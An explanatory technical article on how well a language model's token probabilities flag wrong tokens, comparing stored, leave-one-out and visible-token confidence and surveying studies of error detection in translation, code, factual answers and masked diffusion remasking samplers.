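# How well a language model's confidence flags wrong tokens, and why that confidence goes stale

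## Token probabilities and what it takes to flag an error

A language model writes text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or, in a model that solves Sudoku, a single digit. The model computes a probability for each token it writes, and developers of translation, coding and question-answering systems can use these probabilities to pick out the tokens that are most likely wrong. Suppose a model gave a token a probability of 95% when it wrote it. Whether a reader can trust that token once the rest of the text is written depends on what text the model had in its input when it computed the probability, and on what counts as an error.

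Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which in modern language models often holds more than 100,000 entries, according to Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) in the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models*. The network takes a context as input, meaning the prompt and whatever other text is already in place, and computes one score for each vocabulary entry at a given position. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

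p(v ∣ context) = exp(zᵥ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ)

Here zᵥ is the score of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three candidates, with scores of 4, 0.5 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. A token's confidence is the probability the model assigns it at a particular position in a particular context. The same token at the same position generally has a different confidence in a different context.

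### Two ways of generating text

Most language models work from left to right. Such a model, also called autoregressive, scores token i given only the tokens before it:

p(xᵢ ∣ x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The formulas here leave out the prompt, though it is also part of the context. To write "have a water bottle", the model scores "have" given the prompt, then "a" given "have", then "water" given "have a". Each score depends only on the context before the word, so running the model again over the same opening words gives "water" the same probability, even if later words show that it was a bad choice.

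A masked diffusion model fills in blanks instead. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, set out the usual training procedure. For each training text, the developers draw a masking rate between 0 and 1 and replace each token, with that probability, by a mask symbol. The network receives the partly masked text z, and training raises the probability of the original tokens by minimising

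−Σ log p(xᵢ ∣ z), summed over the masked positions i.

Only masked tokens contribute to this sum. The masking rate varies widely, so the same network learns to predict tokens both from nearly complete texts and from almost fully masked ones.

To generate, the model starts from a sequence that consists entirely of masks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, break each step into two moves: choose some of the masked positions, then fill each of them with a token from the network's distribution at that position. A single run of the network, called a forward pass, supplies the distributions for all masked positions at once. If s is the partial state at that step, with some positions filled and the others still masked, the probability of the new token is

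p(xᵢ ∣ s)

This formula can have both known tokens and gaps on either side of position i, unlike the left-to-right one. The sampler, the program that runs the loop, decides which positions to fill. *Re-evaluating Confidence Remasking in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Frković, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes three common rules: pick positions at random, pick the few where the most probable token has the highest probability, or pick every position where that probability exceeds a threshold. The last rule always fills at least one position so that the process cannot stall. Once the sampler commits a token, it keeps it to the end unless it has a rule for remasking, which means turning committed tokens back into masks.

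The phrase "have a water bottle" comes from an illustration by Kim and colleagues, and a variant of it with invented numbers shows the process at work. Let the sampler fill two positions per step:

□ □ □ □ → □ a water □ → eat a water bottle

After the first step, the network has "a water" in its input. At the opening position, it assigns probabilities of 0.45 to "eat", 0.30 to "have" and 0.25 to "carry". At the final position, it assigns 0.55 to "bottle" and 0.45 to "melon". The sampler takes the most probable token at each position, which produces "eat a water bottle". "Eat" was the most probable opening token because the phrase could still have ended in "melon", but the sampler ruled that out by choosing "bottle" in the same step.

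### Three confidences for the same token

The table compares three ways to measure a token's confidence after the sequence around it has changed, using "eat" in the finished phrase as the example. Here, s is the partial state just before the sampler committed the token, x is the current sequence, and x₋ᵢ is x with position i masked.

| Confidence | In symbols | Tokens in the network's input | Input when scoring "eat" | Extra passes to score n tokens |
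|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | p(xᵢ ∣ s) | Only those committed in earlier steps | □ a water □ | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | p(xᵢ ∣ x₋ᵢ) | All current tokens except the one at position i | □ a water bottle | n |
| Visible-token | p(xᵢ ∣ x) | All current tokens, including the one at position i | eat a water bottle | 1 |

The stored confidence of "eat" stays at 0.45 however the phrase turns out. Its leave-one-out confidence would be close to zero, say 0.01, because "eat" is an unlikely word before "a water bottle". *CoDR* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the stored confidence minus the leave-one-out confidence, here 0.44, confidence drift. The paper treats a large positive drift as a sign that the newer context supports the token less, though the token is not necessarily wrong. In this example, the leave-one-out confidence of "bottle" is also close to zero, since "melon" is the natural word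 after "eat a water". The two low scores show that the words conflict, and changing either one could fix the phrase.

Leave-one-out scoring needs a separate input for each token, so checking a 256-token answer once takes 256 forward passes. Visible-token confidence, which Frković and colleagues call native confidence, takes a single pass for the whole sequence, but its meaning is doubtful. The network already has the token in its input, and standard training only covers predictions at masked positions. Kim and colleagues point out that the output at an unmasked position has no grounding in what the model learned to estimate. It may still be useful, but only experiments can show that.

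For a left-to-right model, these distinctions mostly disappear because the context for token i is the text before i. That text does not change, so recomputing the score gives the stored value.

A fresh leave-one-out score can also be low for a harmless reason. Kim and colleagues give the example of "I □ to school", where "school" is fine but gets a low probability because many other destinations would fit as well. In "I eat a apple strudel", "a" is a mistake, and its score is low because "an" and "the" get nearly all the probability. The two cases can't be distinguished by the low score alone.

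### Calibration and discrimination

The simplest way to use confidence is to flag every token whose probability falls below a threshold. How well this works depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated if, among all predictions with the same confidence, the proportion that are correct equals that confidence. About 19 in 20 of the tokens that a calibrated model gives 95% probability are correct, but calibration doesn't identify which ones are wrong. Discrimination is a score's ability to rank wrong tokens below correct ones.

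Even when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, most of the tokens it flags can be correct. Suppose a model gives 950 of 1,000 tokens a confidence of 0.99 and the other 50 a confidence of 0.60, both perfectly calibrated. On average, the large group contains 9.5 errors and the small group 20. Flagging every token below 0.9 therefore catches 20 of the 29.5 expected errors, but 30 of the 50 flags are false. No other threshold does better, because the remaining errors have the same score as about 940 correct tokens, and catching them would mean flagging everything.

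A model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between correct and wrong tokens. If it gave every one of these tokens a confidence of 0.9705, the overall share of correct tokens, it would still be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for finding errors. Subtracting 0.3 from every score in the original example, by contrast, ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. A threshold of 0.9 would then flag all 1,000 tokens, while a threshold of 0.5 would flag the same 50 as before. Using one model's threshold on another therefore relies on the values of the scores as well as their order.

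The studies in the later sections use five measures of how well a score finds errors. The right-hand column gives each measure's value for the 1,000 tokens.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The share of flagged tokens that are wrong | 0.40 |
| Recall | The share of wrong tokens that the flags catch | 0.68 |
| AUROC | The chance that a random correct token scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half; guessing gives 0.5 | 0.82 |
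| Average precision | Precision averaged over all levels of recall as the threshold loosens; guessing gives the share of tokens that are wrong | 0.28 |
| Top-K hit rate | The share of sequences with at least one wrong token among the K lowest-scoring positions | Depends on how the tokens divide into sequences |

The same ranking of tokens has an AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.82, which sounds good, and an average precision of 0.28, which sounds poor. Correct tokens outnumber wrong ones by about 33 to 1, so flagging even a modest share of the correct tokens can produce more false alarms than real errors. This imbalance lowers average precision but does not affect AUROC. An average precision of 0.28 is strong where 3% of tokens are wrong but worse than guessing where 34% are, so it has to be read alongside the error rate of the data.

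### What counts as a wrong token

All of these measures require a judgment about which tokens are wrong, and training does not provide one. Training ties a token's probability to how often such a token appears in such a context. According to Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, high probability therefore means typical, not correct. Typical tokens are often correct as well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants, are remarkably well calibrated on the meaning of their answers, even though their training scored only individual tokens. That result comes from four datasets and concerns whole answers, so it does not show how far to trust any one token.

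Studies of flagging use "wrong" in three senses. In Sudoku and code, a token is wrong if it breaks a rule or makes a test fail. Zhang and colleagues built a set of code errors by taking working programs, swapping one to five tokens in each for others of the same kind, such as one comparison operator for another, and keeping only the programs that then failed their tests. Because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, they know where each one is. When a program written by a model fails a test, they know only that it contains an error, not which token is wrong.

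A token can also be wrong because it states something false. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had a language model with web search look up the names, dates and citations in long answers and label each one. Every token in an item took that item's label, and items without enough evidence either way counted as fabricated. The labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 729 of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unaltered items. Labelling whole items also hides which tokens are wrong. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are false.

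In translation, a token usually counts as wrong if a person changed it or marked it as an error. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared three collections of translations in which people had changed or marked about 34%, 17% and 5% of the tokens. Some of those changes reflect taste. In one collection, six professional translators edited the same machine translations, and one translator's edits predicted the others' with an average precision of 0.28, against 0.17 for guessing. A confidence score that agrees only loosely with one editor's changes may therefore do about as well as another editor would.

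## How well generation-time probability marks errors in left-to-right text

In left-to-right text, a token's probability doesn't change when the model recomputes it, but it can still be a poor indicator of errors. In translation, code and factual answers, low probability usually identifies wrong tokens better than chance, though often only slightly.

### Four ways the probability misleads

The probabilities in the examples below are made up.

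A correct token can get a low probability because the model splits probability among several correct wordings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia almost always answers Canberra, but in different wordings. For the first word, it gives 0.45 to "Canberra", 0.35 to "The" (as in "The capital is Canberra"), 0.15 to "It" and 0.05 to everything else. At least 95% of the probability leads to the right answer, yet if the sampler picks "The", a threshold of 0.5 flags it. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) discusses this effect under its usual name, surface-form competition. Adding up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing corrects for it when answers are short. This is harder for longer texts, which make several claims at once, and for hedged answers of any length, because it is unclear how much of the probability of "probably heads" should count towards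 "heads". The effect also occurs in code. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a new variable can have any of dozens of sensible names, so whichever one the model writes gets a low probability.

After a mistake, the model scores the next tokens as if the mistake were true. Suppose it writes that a woman born in Oslo was born in "Lyon, France". It gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.10, but it gives "France" 0.97 because "Lyon" is already in the context. A threshold of 0.5 therefore flags only "Lyon", although both words are false. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens so far would flag "France" too, since 0.10 × 0.97 is still about 0.10. But the product also shrinks in correct text, falling below 0.5 after 23 tokens at 0.97 each.

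A model can also assign high probability to a wrong answer. If it gives "Istanbul" a probability of 0.90 and "Ankara" 0.08 as the capital of Turkey, any threshold low enough to leave most correct tokens unflagged will also miss this error.

Finally, evidence that arrives later never enters the score. Suppose a model has written "The train leaves in" and has two candidates for the next word, "a" at 0.75 and "an" at 0.25. It writes "a". The word after that turns out to be "hour", which has a probability of 0.001 after "a" and 0.6 after "an". Bayes' rule gives the probability of "a" once "hour" is in view:

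p(a ∣ hour) = (0.75 × 0.001) / (0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 0.005

The stored probability of "a" is still 0.75. A threshold does raise an alarm here, but on "hour", which is the word to keep.

Rescoring tokens with the later text in view would solve part of this problem. It would flag "a" and stop flagging "The", since little else fits before "capital is Canberra". It would not help with "Istanbul", and "France" would still look correct as long as "Lyon" was next to it.

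### Translation

Sarti and colleagues tested several scores for finding errors in the output of three translation systems. mBART-50, which has about 680 million parameters, had translated Wikipedia text from English into six languages. NLLB, with 3.3 billion, had translated social media posts and biomedical abstracts from English into Italian and Dutch. Aya23, a general language model with 35 billion, had translated text from English into five languages and from Czech into Ukrainian. They fed each finished translation back through the system that had produced it, recorded the probability of every token, and computed its surprisal, −log p. Surprisal ranks tokens in the reverse order of their probability, so the two are equivalent for finding errors.

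For NLLB, six translators per language edited the same texts without any highlighting to influence them. The table shows how well each score predicted which tokens a translator changed, measured by average precision and averaged over the six translators.

| Score | English to Italian | English to Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Surprisal | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Variance of surprisal over ten noisy runs | 0.22 | 0.31 |
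| XCOMET-XXL, yes-or-no labels | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| XCOMET-XXL, probability of an error | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Another translator's edits | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Surprisal is better than guessing by about half in Italian and a third in Dutch. The best score that needs no training is how much a token's surprisal varies across ten runs of the model, each with a random part of the network switched off, so it requires ten passes instead of one.

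XCOMET-XXL is a separate model with 10.7 billion parameters, trained on human annotations of translation errors. Its standard yes-or-no labels do no better than surprisal here because they mark few tokens. On the Italian Wikipedia translations, 51% to 60% of the tokens marked by XCOMET's two sizes were errors, but the labels found only 26% to 32% of all errors. When Sarti and colleagues instead used the probability XCOMET assigns to an error, it scored highest in the table, above even the average human editor. That comparison favors XCOMET, because a translator's edits are also yes-or-no and can't be adjusted to trade precision against recall. When each method is scored at its single best threshold, the humans do better than XCOMET in Italian and about as well in Dutch.

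How well surprisal appears to mark errors depends heavily on whose edits are used to identify them. On the same Italian translations, its average precision is 0.11 against the edits of one translator, who changed 8% of the tokens, and 0.30 against those of another, who changed 22%. When the researchers counted how many translators had changed each token, the correlation between that count and the scores rose as they added translators.

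A token can also look safe because of the token before it. One English sentence describes people who "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps. NLLB translated the phrase as *un salto in più*, literally "an extra jump", and most of the translators rewrote it. The model splits *salto* into two tokens, and the variance score was 0.59 for "sal" and 0.00 for "to". After "sal", the model is almost certain to produce "to", so the second half of the wrong word gets the lowest possible score.

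The stronger Aya23 made fewer errors, which annotators marked directly rather than by editing. On its output, surprisal reached an average precision of 0.08, compared with 0.05 for guessing and 0.16 for the best version of XCOMET, a trained system. Czech to Ukrainian was an exception, because entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across its vocabulary, reached 0.20, slightly above XCOMET's 0.19.

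### Code

By 2023, researchers already had doubts about highlighting low-probability tokens in code. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution from Codex, an early OpenAI code model. Each programmer did one task with no highlights, one with highlights on tokens with a probability below 0.694, and one with highlights on tokens that other programmers had tended to edit. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same number of characters.

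| Measure | No highlights | Low probability | Likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, capped at 10 minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | n/a | 26.1% | 64.7% |
| Other tokens changed | 20.7% | 19.1% | 12.9% |

Programmers finished significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the difference in tests passed was not statistically significant. Low-probability highlights fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return", where the program could have continued in several ways. They missed obvious mistakes, including a function with the wrong name and the keyword "end", which does not exist in Python. In a task that required removing a single stray "0", the low-probability highlights marked only correct code.

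The comparison favored the edit-based highlights because they were drawn from the edits of people who had already repaired the same programs, six people per program. The study therefore shows how useful good highlights could be, but not how to produce them for new code. The result for low-probability highlights does not depend on this advantage. Programmers changed about a quarter of the tokens highlighted for low probability, compared with a fifth of all tokens when they saw no highlights.

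Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, place highlights without using edit data. Their method draws 31 completions from a code model and picks the most probable one as the suggestion. It treats all 31 as programs the user might have wanted, and marks the regions of the suggestion that would often need changing to match them. They compared the marks with what programmers had written in 45,000 examples from Java, JavaScript, C++ and Python files. They measured F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The sampling method reached 0.72, while the best of three thresholds on token probability reached 0.64. The token-probability thresholds missed likely tokens that depended on an unlikely one, the same problem as "France" after "Lyon". A threshold on the product of all probabilities so far reached 0.42 at best.

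Code that differs from the original file can still work. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, came closer to marking actual errors by using tests. They had GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempt 1,775 programming problems. When a program failed its tests, two stronger models tried to repair it with as few changes as possible, and the researchers kept the smallest patch that passed. If no patch passed, they used a reference solution where one existed. They counted every token that the repair changed as wrong, along with every line containing such a token. To score a line's confidence from raw token probability, they took the lowest probability of any token in it.

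They judged the confidences with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of being correct and the outcome, which is 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

B = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

This depends on how common errors are, so they compared it with a forecast that gives every line the overall share of correct lines, q. That forecast scores q(1 − q), and the Brier skill score is

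1 − B / (q(1 − q))

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and the constant forecast has a skill of 0. Skill can easily be negative. For example, if 80% of lines are correct, the constant forecast has a Brier score of 0.16, while full confidence in every line has a Brier score of 0.20 and therefore a skill of −0.25.

The table shows the results for lines. The rescaled columns show them after a two-parameter curve, fitted to labelled examples, corrects confidences that are too high or too low.

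| Method | GPT-4o: AUROC | Skill, raw | Skill, rescaled | Qwen: AUROC | Skill, raw | Skill, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.55 | −1.18 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among several samples | 0.72 | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Confidence the model states for each line | 0.75 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.71 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| Probe on a 0.5B model | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
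| Probe on a 7B model | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Raw token probability did worse than the constant forecast for both models. Rescaling fixed the calibration, but skill was still only 0.03 and 0.01, because token probability did not separate wrong tokens from correct ones well. For single tokens, the AUROC was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. This one used the activations of a Qwen model processing the code, so it could be applied to GPT-4o's programs without access to GPT-4o. Qwen models also process text from left to right, so their activations at a given line contain no information about later lines. The probe's advantage therefore comes mainly from training on labelled errors, not from access to more of the program.

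Its skill of about 0.2 should be read with some caution. The problems came from four collections that varied widely in difficulty, with GPT-4o solving 85% of one and 24% of another, and a probe can gain some skill just by distinguishing the kinds of problem. When Gros and Devanbu trained the smaller probe on three collections and tested it on GPT-4o's programs from the fourth, its raw skill was at most 0.06 and fell to −0.47 on the easiest collection. On functions from real GitHub projects, its skill was only 0.08 even after rescaling. Many of the "minimal" repairs were also large. In the biggest collection, they changed an average of 46% of the tokens in GPT-4o's failed programs, so a changed token there may be part of a rewrite rather than an error.

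### Factual answers

A model can get a fact wrong because it never learned it, or despite answering correctly at other times. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) separated the two cases. It tested models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions from two trivia collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times by random sampling. A model counted as knowing an answer only if all six responses matched the reference exactly. The base models met this standard on about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and a third of those from Natural Questions.

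The researchers then asked the known questions again in different words. Some prompts included an instruction to be accurate, while others imitated ordinary requests or contained typing errors. The base models got about 4% to 14% of these questions wrong. When told to stick to facts and precision, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox under a similar instruction.

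To decide which of these errors were highly certain, Simhi and colleagues used three measures: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, they took equal numbers of wrong and correct answers and set the threshold t that minimised

(wrong answers with certainty above t) + (correct answers with certainty below t)

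This threshold separates the two groups best, yet 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions scored above it, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. With first-token probability, the share for the base Mistral model was 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions.

The same confident errors recurred across differently worded prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, the sets of confident errors from different prompts overlapped by 26% to 41% when confidence was measured by first-token probability, against 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 13% to 27%, against 4% to 10%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, had found a similar share of confident errors and a clear effect of chat training. In one of its settings, about a fifth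 of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about a fifth of the errors from the version trained to follow instructions had 0.9 or more.

These percentages are shares of errors rather than of all answers. If a model knows the answers to 100 questions but gets 10 wrong, and is certain in 30% of those cases, it makes three confident errors per 100 questions. But the test for prior knowledge excludes falsehoods the model has learned as facts. A model that reliably names Istanbul as Turkey's capital would fail that test, so the 9% to 43% range omits the most persistent kind of confident error.

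Wagner and Abend argue that token probabilities should not be expected to show how likely a statement is to be true. Their main example is a biased coin. If it lands heads 60% of the time, a model that imitates written reports of coin tosses should give "heads" a probability equal to its share of those reports, which may not be 60% because people report some events more often than others. A model that has to predict the next toss should always choose heads, so its token probability for "heads" should be 1. It would then be right 60% of the time, whereas choosing heads 60% of the time and tails 40% of the time would make it right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The right output is 0.6 only when someone asks for the probability itself, and the number would then appear in the text of the answer.

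Initial training on text teaches a model to imitate reports. Later training rewards good answers, which pushes the model towards always giving its best guess. On this view, overconfident token probabilities in chat models are a predictable result of the training goal, and calibrating them against the truth confuses two quantities. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state its probabilities in words or numbers. They accept that current models often do this badly, but attribute this to gaps in knowledge or reasoning that better training can close.

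The argument is strongest against reading 0.9 as "90% likely to be true". It does not rule out using the number as a flag, which only requires wrong tokens to score lower than correct ones. The number is also sometimes close to the actual accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found base models well calibrated on the meaning of their answers. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in Google's Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had a smaller average gap from accuracy, at 0.13 against 0.20 for token probability. The two were about equal at telling right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76.

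### Signals formed after the token

The sampler uses a token's probability to choose the token, so that probability cannot reflect any check made afterwards. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma always write the most probable token. That token's probability can be low, but no alternative at the same position has a higher one. To find out whether the model forms a separate judgement once its answer is complete, they showed it the answer, asked whether it was correct, and then let it answer again.

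Gemma first answered 75.5% of the questions correctly. It then confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. At those rates, it would reject about 93 out of 1,000 answers, of which about 78 would be wrong. Accuracy rose to 79.2% on the second attempt.

Among wrong answers, token probability predicted which ones Gemma would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while the confidence Gemma had stated earlier reached 0.737. A probe that the researchers trained on activations at the line break just after the answer reached 0.958. At that point, the network has processed the question and the whole answer, but not the request to check it. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer inside the network, restoring the line-break activations recovered some of the model's ability to reject errors, so these activations help produce the verdict.

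The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's own verdict on its wrong answers, and that verdict is wrong two times out of three. It does not mean that the probe finds 96% of errors. When Gemma changed a wrong answer on its second attempt, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be correct with a modest AUROC of 0.614, while stated confidence and the other outward signals did no better than chance.

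Another option is to train a model specifically to find wrong tokens. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics with TokenHD, described in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o-mini wrote two solutions to each training problem. Four other models marked passages as wrong, and a further step matched each passage to its exact place in the solution. The researchers averaged the marks into a score for each token, giving more weight to the models whose marks best matched a trusted set of labels, and trained small Qwen3 models to predict these scores. Because most tokens are fine, a detector could do well in training by never flagging anything, so they weighted each kind of token by the other kind's share. If 5% of the tokens in a solution are wrong, the wrong ones get weight 0.95 and the others get 0.05.

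GPT-5 and o3, two OpenAI models, supplied the labels for testing. The table gives the results on Math-500, a set of competition problems.

| Model | F1 on solutions with errors | Tokens left unflagged in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B before training | 0.10 | 98.9% |
| TokenHD-0.6B | 0.64 | 94.8% |
| TokenHD-8B | 0.65 | 98.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.55 | 99.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.71 | 99.9% |

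The smallest detector, with 0.6B parameters, locates errors better than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model about 50 times its size. However, it also flags about 5% of the tokens in correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ-32B. The 8B detector's F1 is barely higher than the 0.6B detector's here, but it raises far fewer of these false alarms. GPT-5 and o3 judged which tokens were wrong, which is a weaker standard than a failed test, though human raters gave the mathematics labels an average of 4.63 out of 5. Min and colleagues compared the detector with models prompted to point out errors, so these figures do not show how far ahead of raw token probability it is.

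It is also possible to give a left-to-right model a little of the later context it normally lacks. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, trained a model to predict a token from the text before it and the token after it:

p(xᵢ ∣ x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₊₁)

They did this by swapping some neighbouring tokens in the training text. The network might read tokens 1, 2 and 4 and then predict token 3, with extra position information indicating which token to predict. When generating, the model first writes two tokens in the usual order. It then resamples the first using the second as context, resamples the second given the new first, and can repeat the cycle. In the train example, it would replace "a" with "an" almost every time. A wider window lets the model resample tokens further back, using more of the text that follows them.

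In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, seeing the next token considerably reduced the prediction error. Gat and colleagues also applied the method to a model with 8 billion parameters during the last tenth of its training, about 100 billion tokens. The model scored a relative 5% to 10% better on common reasoning and coding benchmarks than the same model trained and sampled in the ordinary way. Those scores reflect the quality of the final text and do not directly measure how well the new probabilities would flag errors.

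Gat and colleagues also worked out when redrawing should help. Let e₁ be the error in predicting the first token from the earlier text, e₂ the error in predicting the second after the first, and r the error in predicting the first with the second in view. Their analysis, which assumes that all three errors are small, compares upper limits on the error of the finished pair. The limit is lower with redrawing than without it if

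κ × (r + e₂) / (e₁ + e₂) < 1

If seeing the next token halves the error, so that e₁ = e₂ = 1 and r = 0.5, the fraction is 0.75 and κ must be below 1.33. κ depends on how strongly each of the two tokens predicts the other. It is 1 when one round of redrawing gives a pair that is independent of the starting pair, and it grows without limit as the sampler becomes less likely to leave the starting pair. Suppose the model writes "Hong Kong" where "Buenos Aires" is correct. The sampler sees "Kong" and redraws "Hong", then sees "Hong" and redraws "Kong", however many times it repeats the cycle.

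## Samplers that store a token's probability and use it later

Masked diffusion samplers that can remask filled positions usually remask only some of them, so they need a rule for choosing which ones. The rule that takes the least compute uses stored confidence, which requires no extra forward passes but was computed from an earlier, partially filled sequence.

### Mask-Predict

The idea predates masked diffusion language models. Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Mask-Predict*, used it for machine translation. Their network takes the whole source sentence and a partly masked translation as input, and it predicts the masked words. It first predicts the length of the translation, N tokens, and then the sampler runs for a fixed number of rounds, T. In round 0, it fills all N positions at once. In each later round t, it masks the n tokens with the lowest stored probabilities, where

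n = N × (T − t) / T

The network then predicts those positions again, and the sampler takes the most probable token at each. The new tokens get new scores, while all the others keep their old ones.

With 12 tokens and three rounds, the sampler fills 12 positions, then 8, then 4. In an example from Ghazvininejad and colleagues, round 0 translated a German sentence into English that contained the words "French combat completed completed". Round 1 kept only "The", "20", "November" and the full stop, and replaced the rest, giving a mostly grammatical sentence about the "departure" of French troops. Round 2 changed "departure" to "withdrawal" and "20 November" to "November 20th". The tokens "20" and "November" still had their scores from round 0, which were low enough that the sampler predicted those positions again.

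Ghazvininejad and colleagues acknowledged that some of the stored probabilities were "stale". They tried updating or decaying them in preliminary experiments, but kept the simpler rule because it worked well. It may work well partly because the sampler replaces scores often. Adding up n over all the rounds gives N(T + 1)/2 predictions, so the average position gets 2.5 scores in four rounds and 5.5 in ten, counting the first. Old scores also tend to be low, because the network had less text to go on, so the sampler tends to re-predict the oldest tokens first. The source sentence is also in the input from the start, which limits how much later words can change the meaning of the translation. The rule fails when an old score is high. If a token gets 0.95 in round 0 and later words contradict it, the sampler will probably keep it.

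For English to German, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 18.05 with one round of prediction to 25.94 with four and 27.03 with ten. A left-to-right model of the same size scored 27.74. The share of repeated tokens fell from 16.7% with one round to 1.1% with four. These gains come from predicting words again with more context. They don't show whether using fresh scores would have led to better choices of which words to predict again.

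### ReMDM and its confidence variant

Wang, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling*, introduced ReMDM, a sampler that adds remasking to a masked diffusion model without retraining it. The basic version does not use confidence. A schedule sets the share of positions that should be filled at each step. Let this share be α now and α′ after the next step. The sampler turns each filled token back into a mask with probability σ, and to stay on schedule it fills each masked position with probability

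(α′ − (1 − σ)α) / (1 − α)

Suppose a sequence has 1,000 positions, of which 500 are filled, and the schedule calls for 510 after the next step. With σ = 0.02, the sampler reopens 10 filled positions on average. The formula gives each masked position a 0.04 chance of being filled, so the sampler also fills about 20 of the 500 masked positions, bringing the total filled to about 510. The sampler can't use a σ above the smaller of 1 and (1 − α′)/α. Above the second limit, it would reopen more positions than the schedule leaves masked.

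ReMDM-conf, the confidence variant, reopens some tokens more readily than others:

1. When the sampler fills position i, it stores the probability of the chosen token as ψᵢ.
2. At each later step, it computes a weight for every filled position, wᵢ = exp(−ψᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−ψⱼ), where the sum runs over all filled positions.
3. It reopens position i with probability σ × wᵢ.
4. When it fills the position again, the new token's probability replaces ψᵢ.

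The table works through a sequence with four filled tokens.

| Stored probability ψ | exp(−ψ) | Weight | Chance of reopening if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The sampler is only about twice as likely to reopen the token with a probability of 0.30 as the one with 0.99. Since ψ lies between 0 and 1, exp(−ψ) lies between 1/e and 1, so no weight can be more than e, or about 2.7, times another. This would limit the method even if the stored scores were perfect. Suppose 3% of tokens are wrong, and every wrong token has a score of 0 and every correct one a score of 1. The share of wrong tokens among those the sampler reopens would be

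0.03e / (0.03e + 0.97) ≈ 0.08

Choosing at random would give 0.03. A rule that simply reopened the lowest-scoring tokens would pick only wrong ones until none were left.

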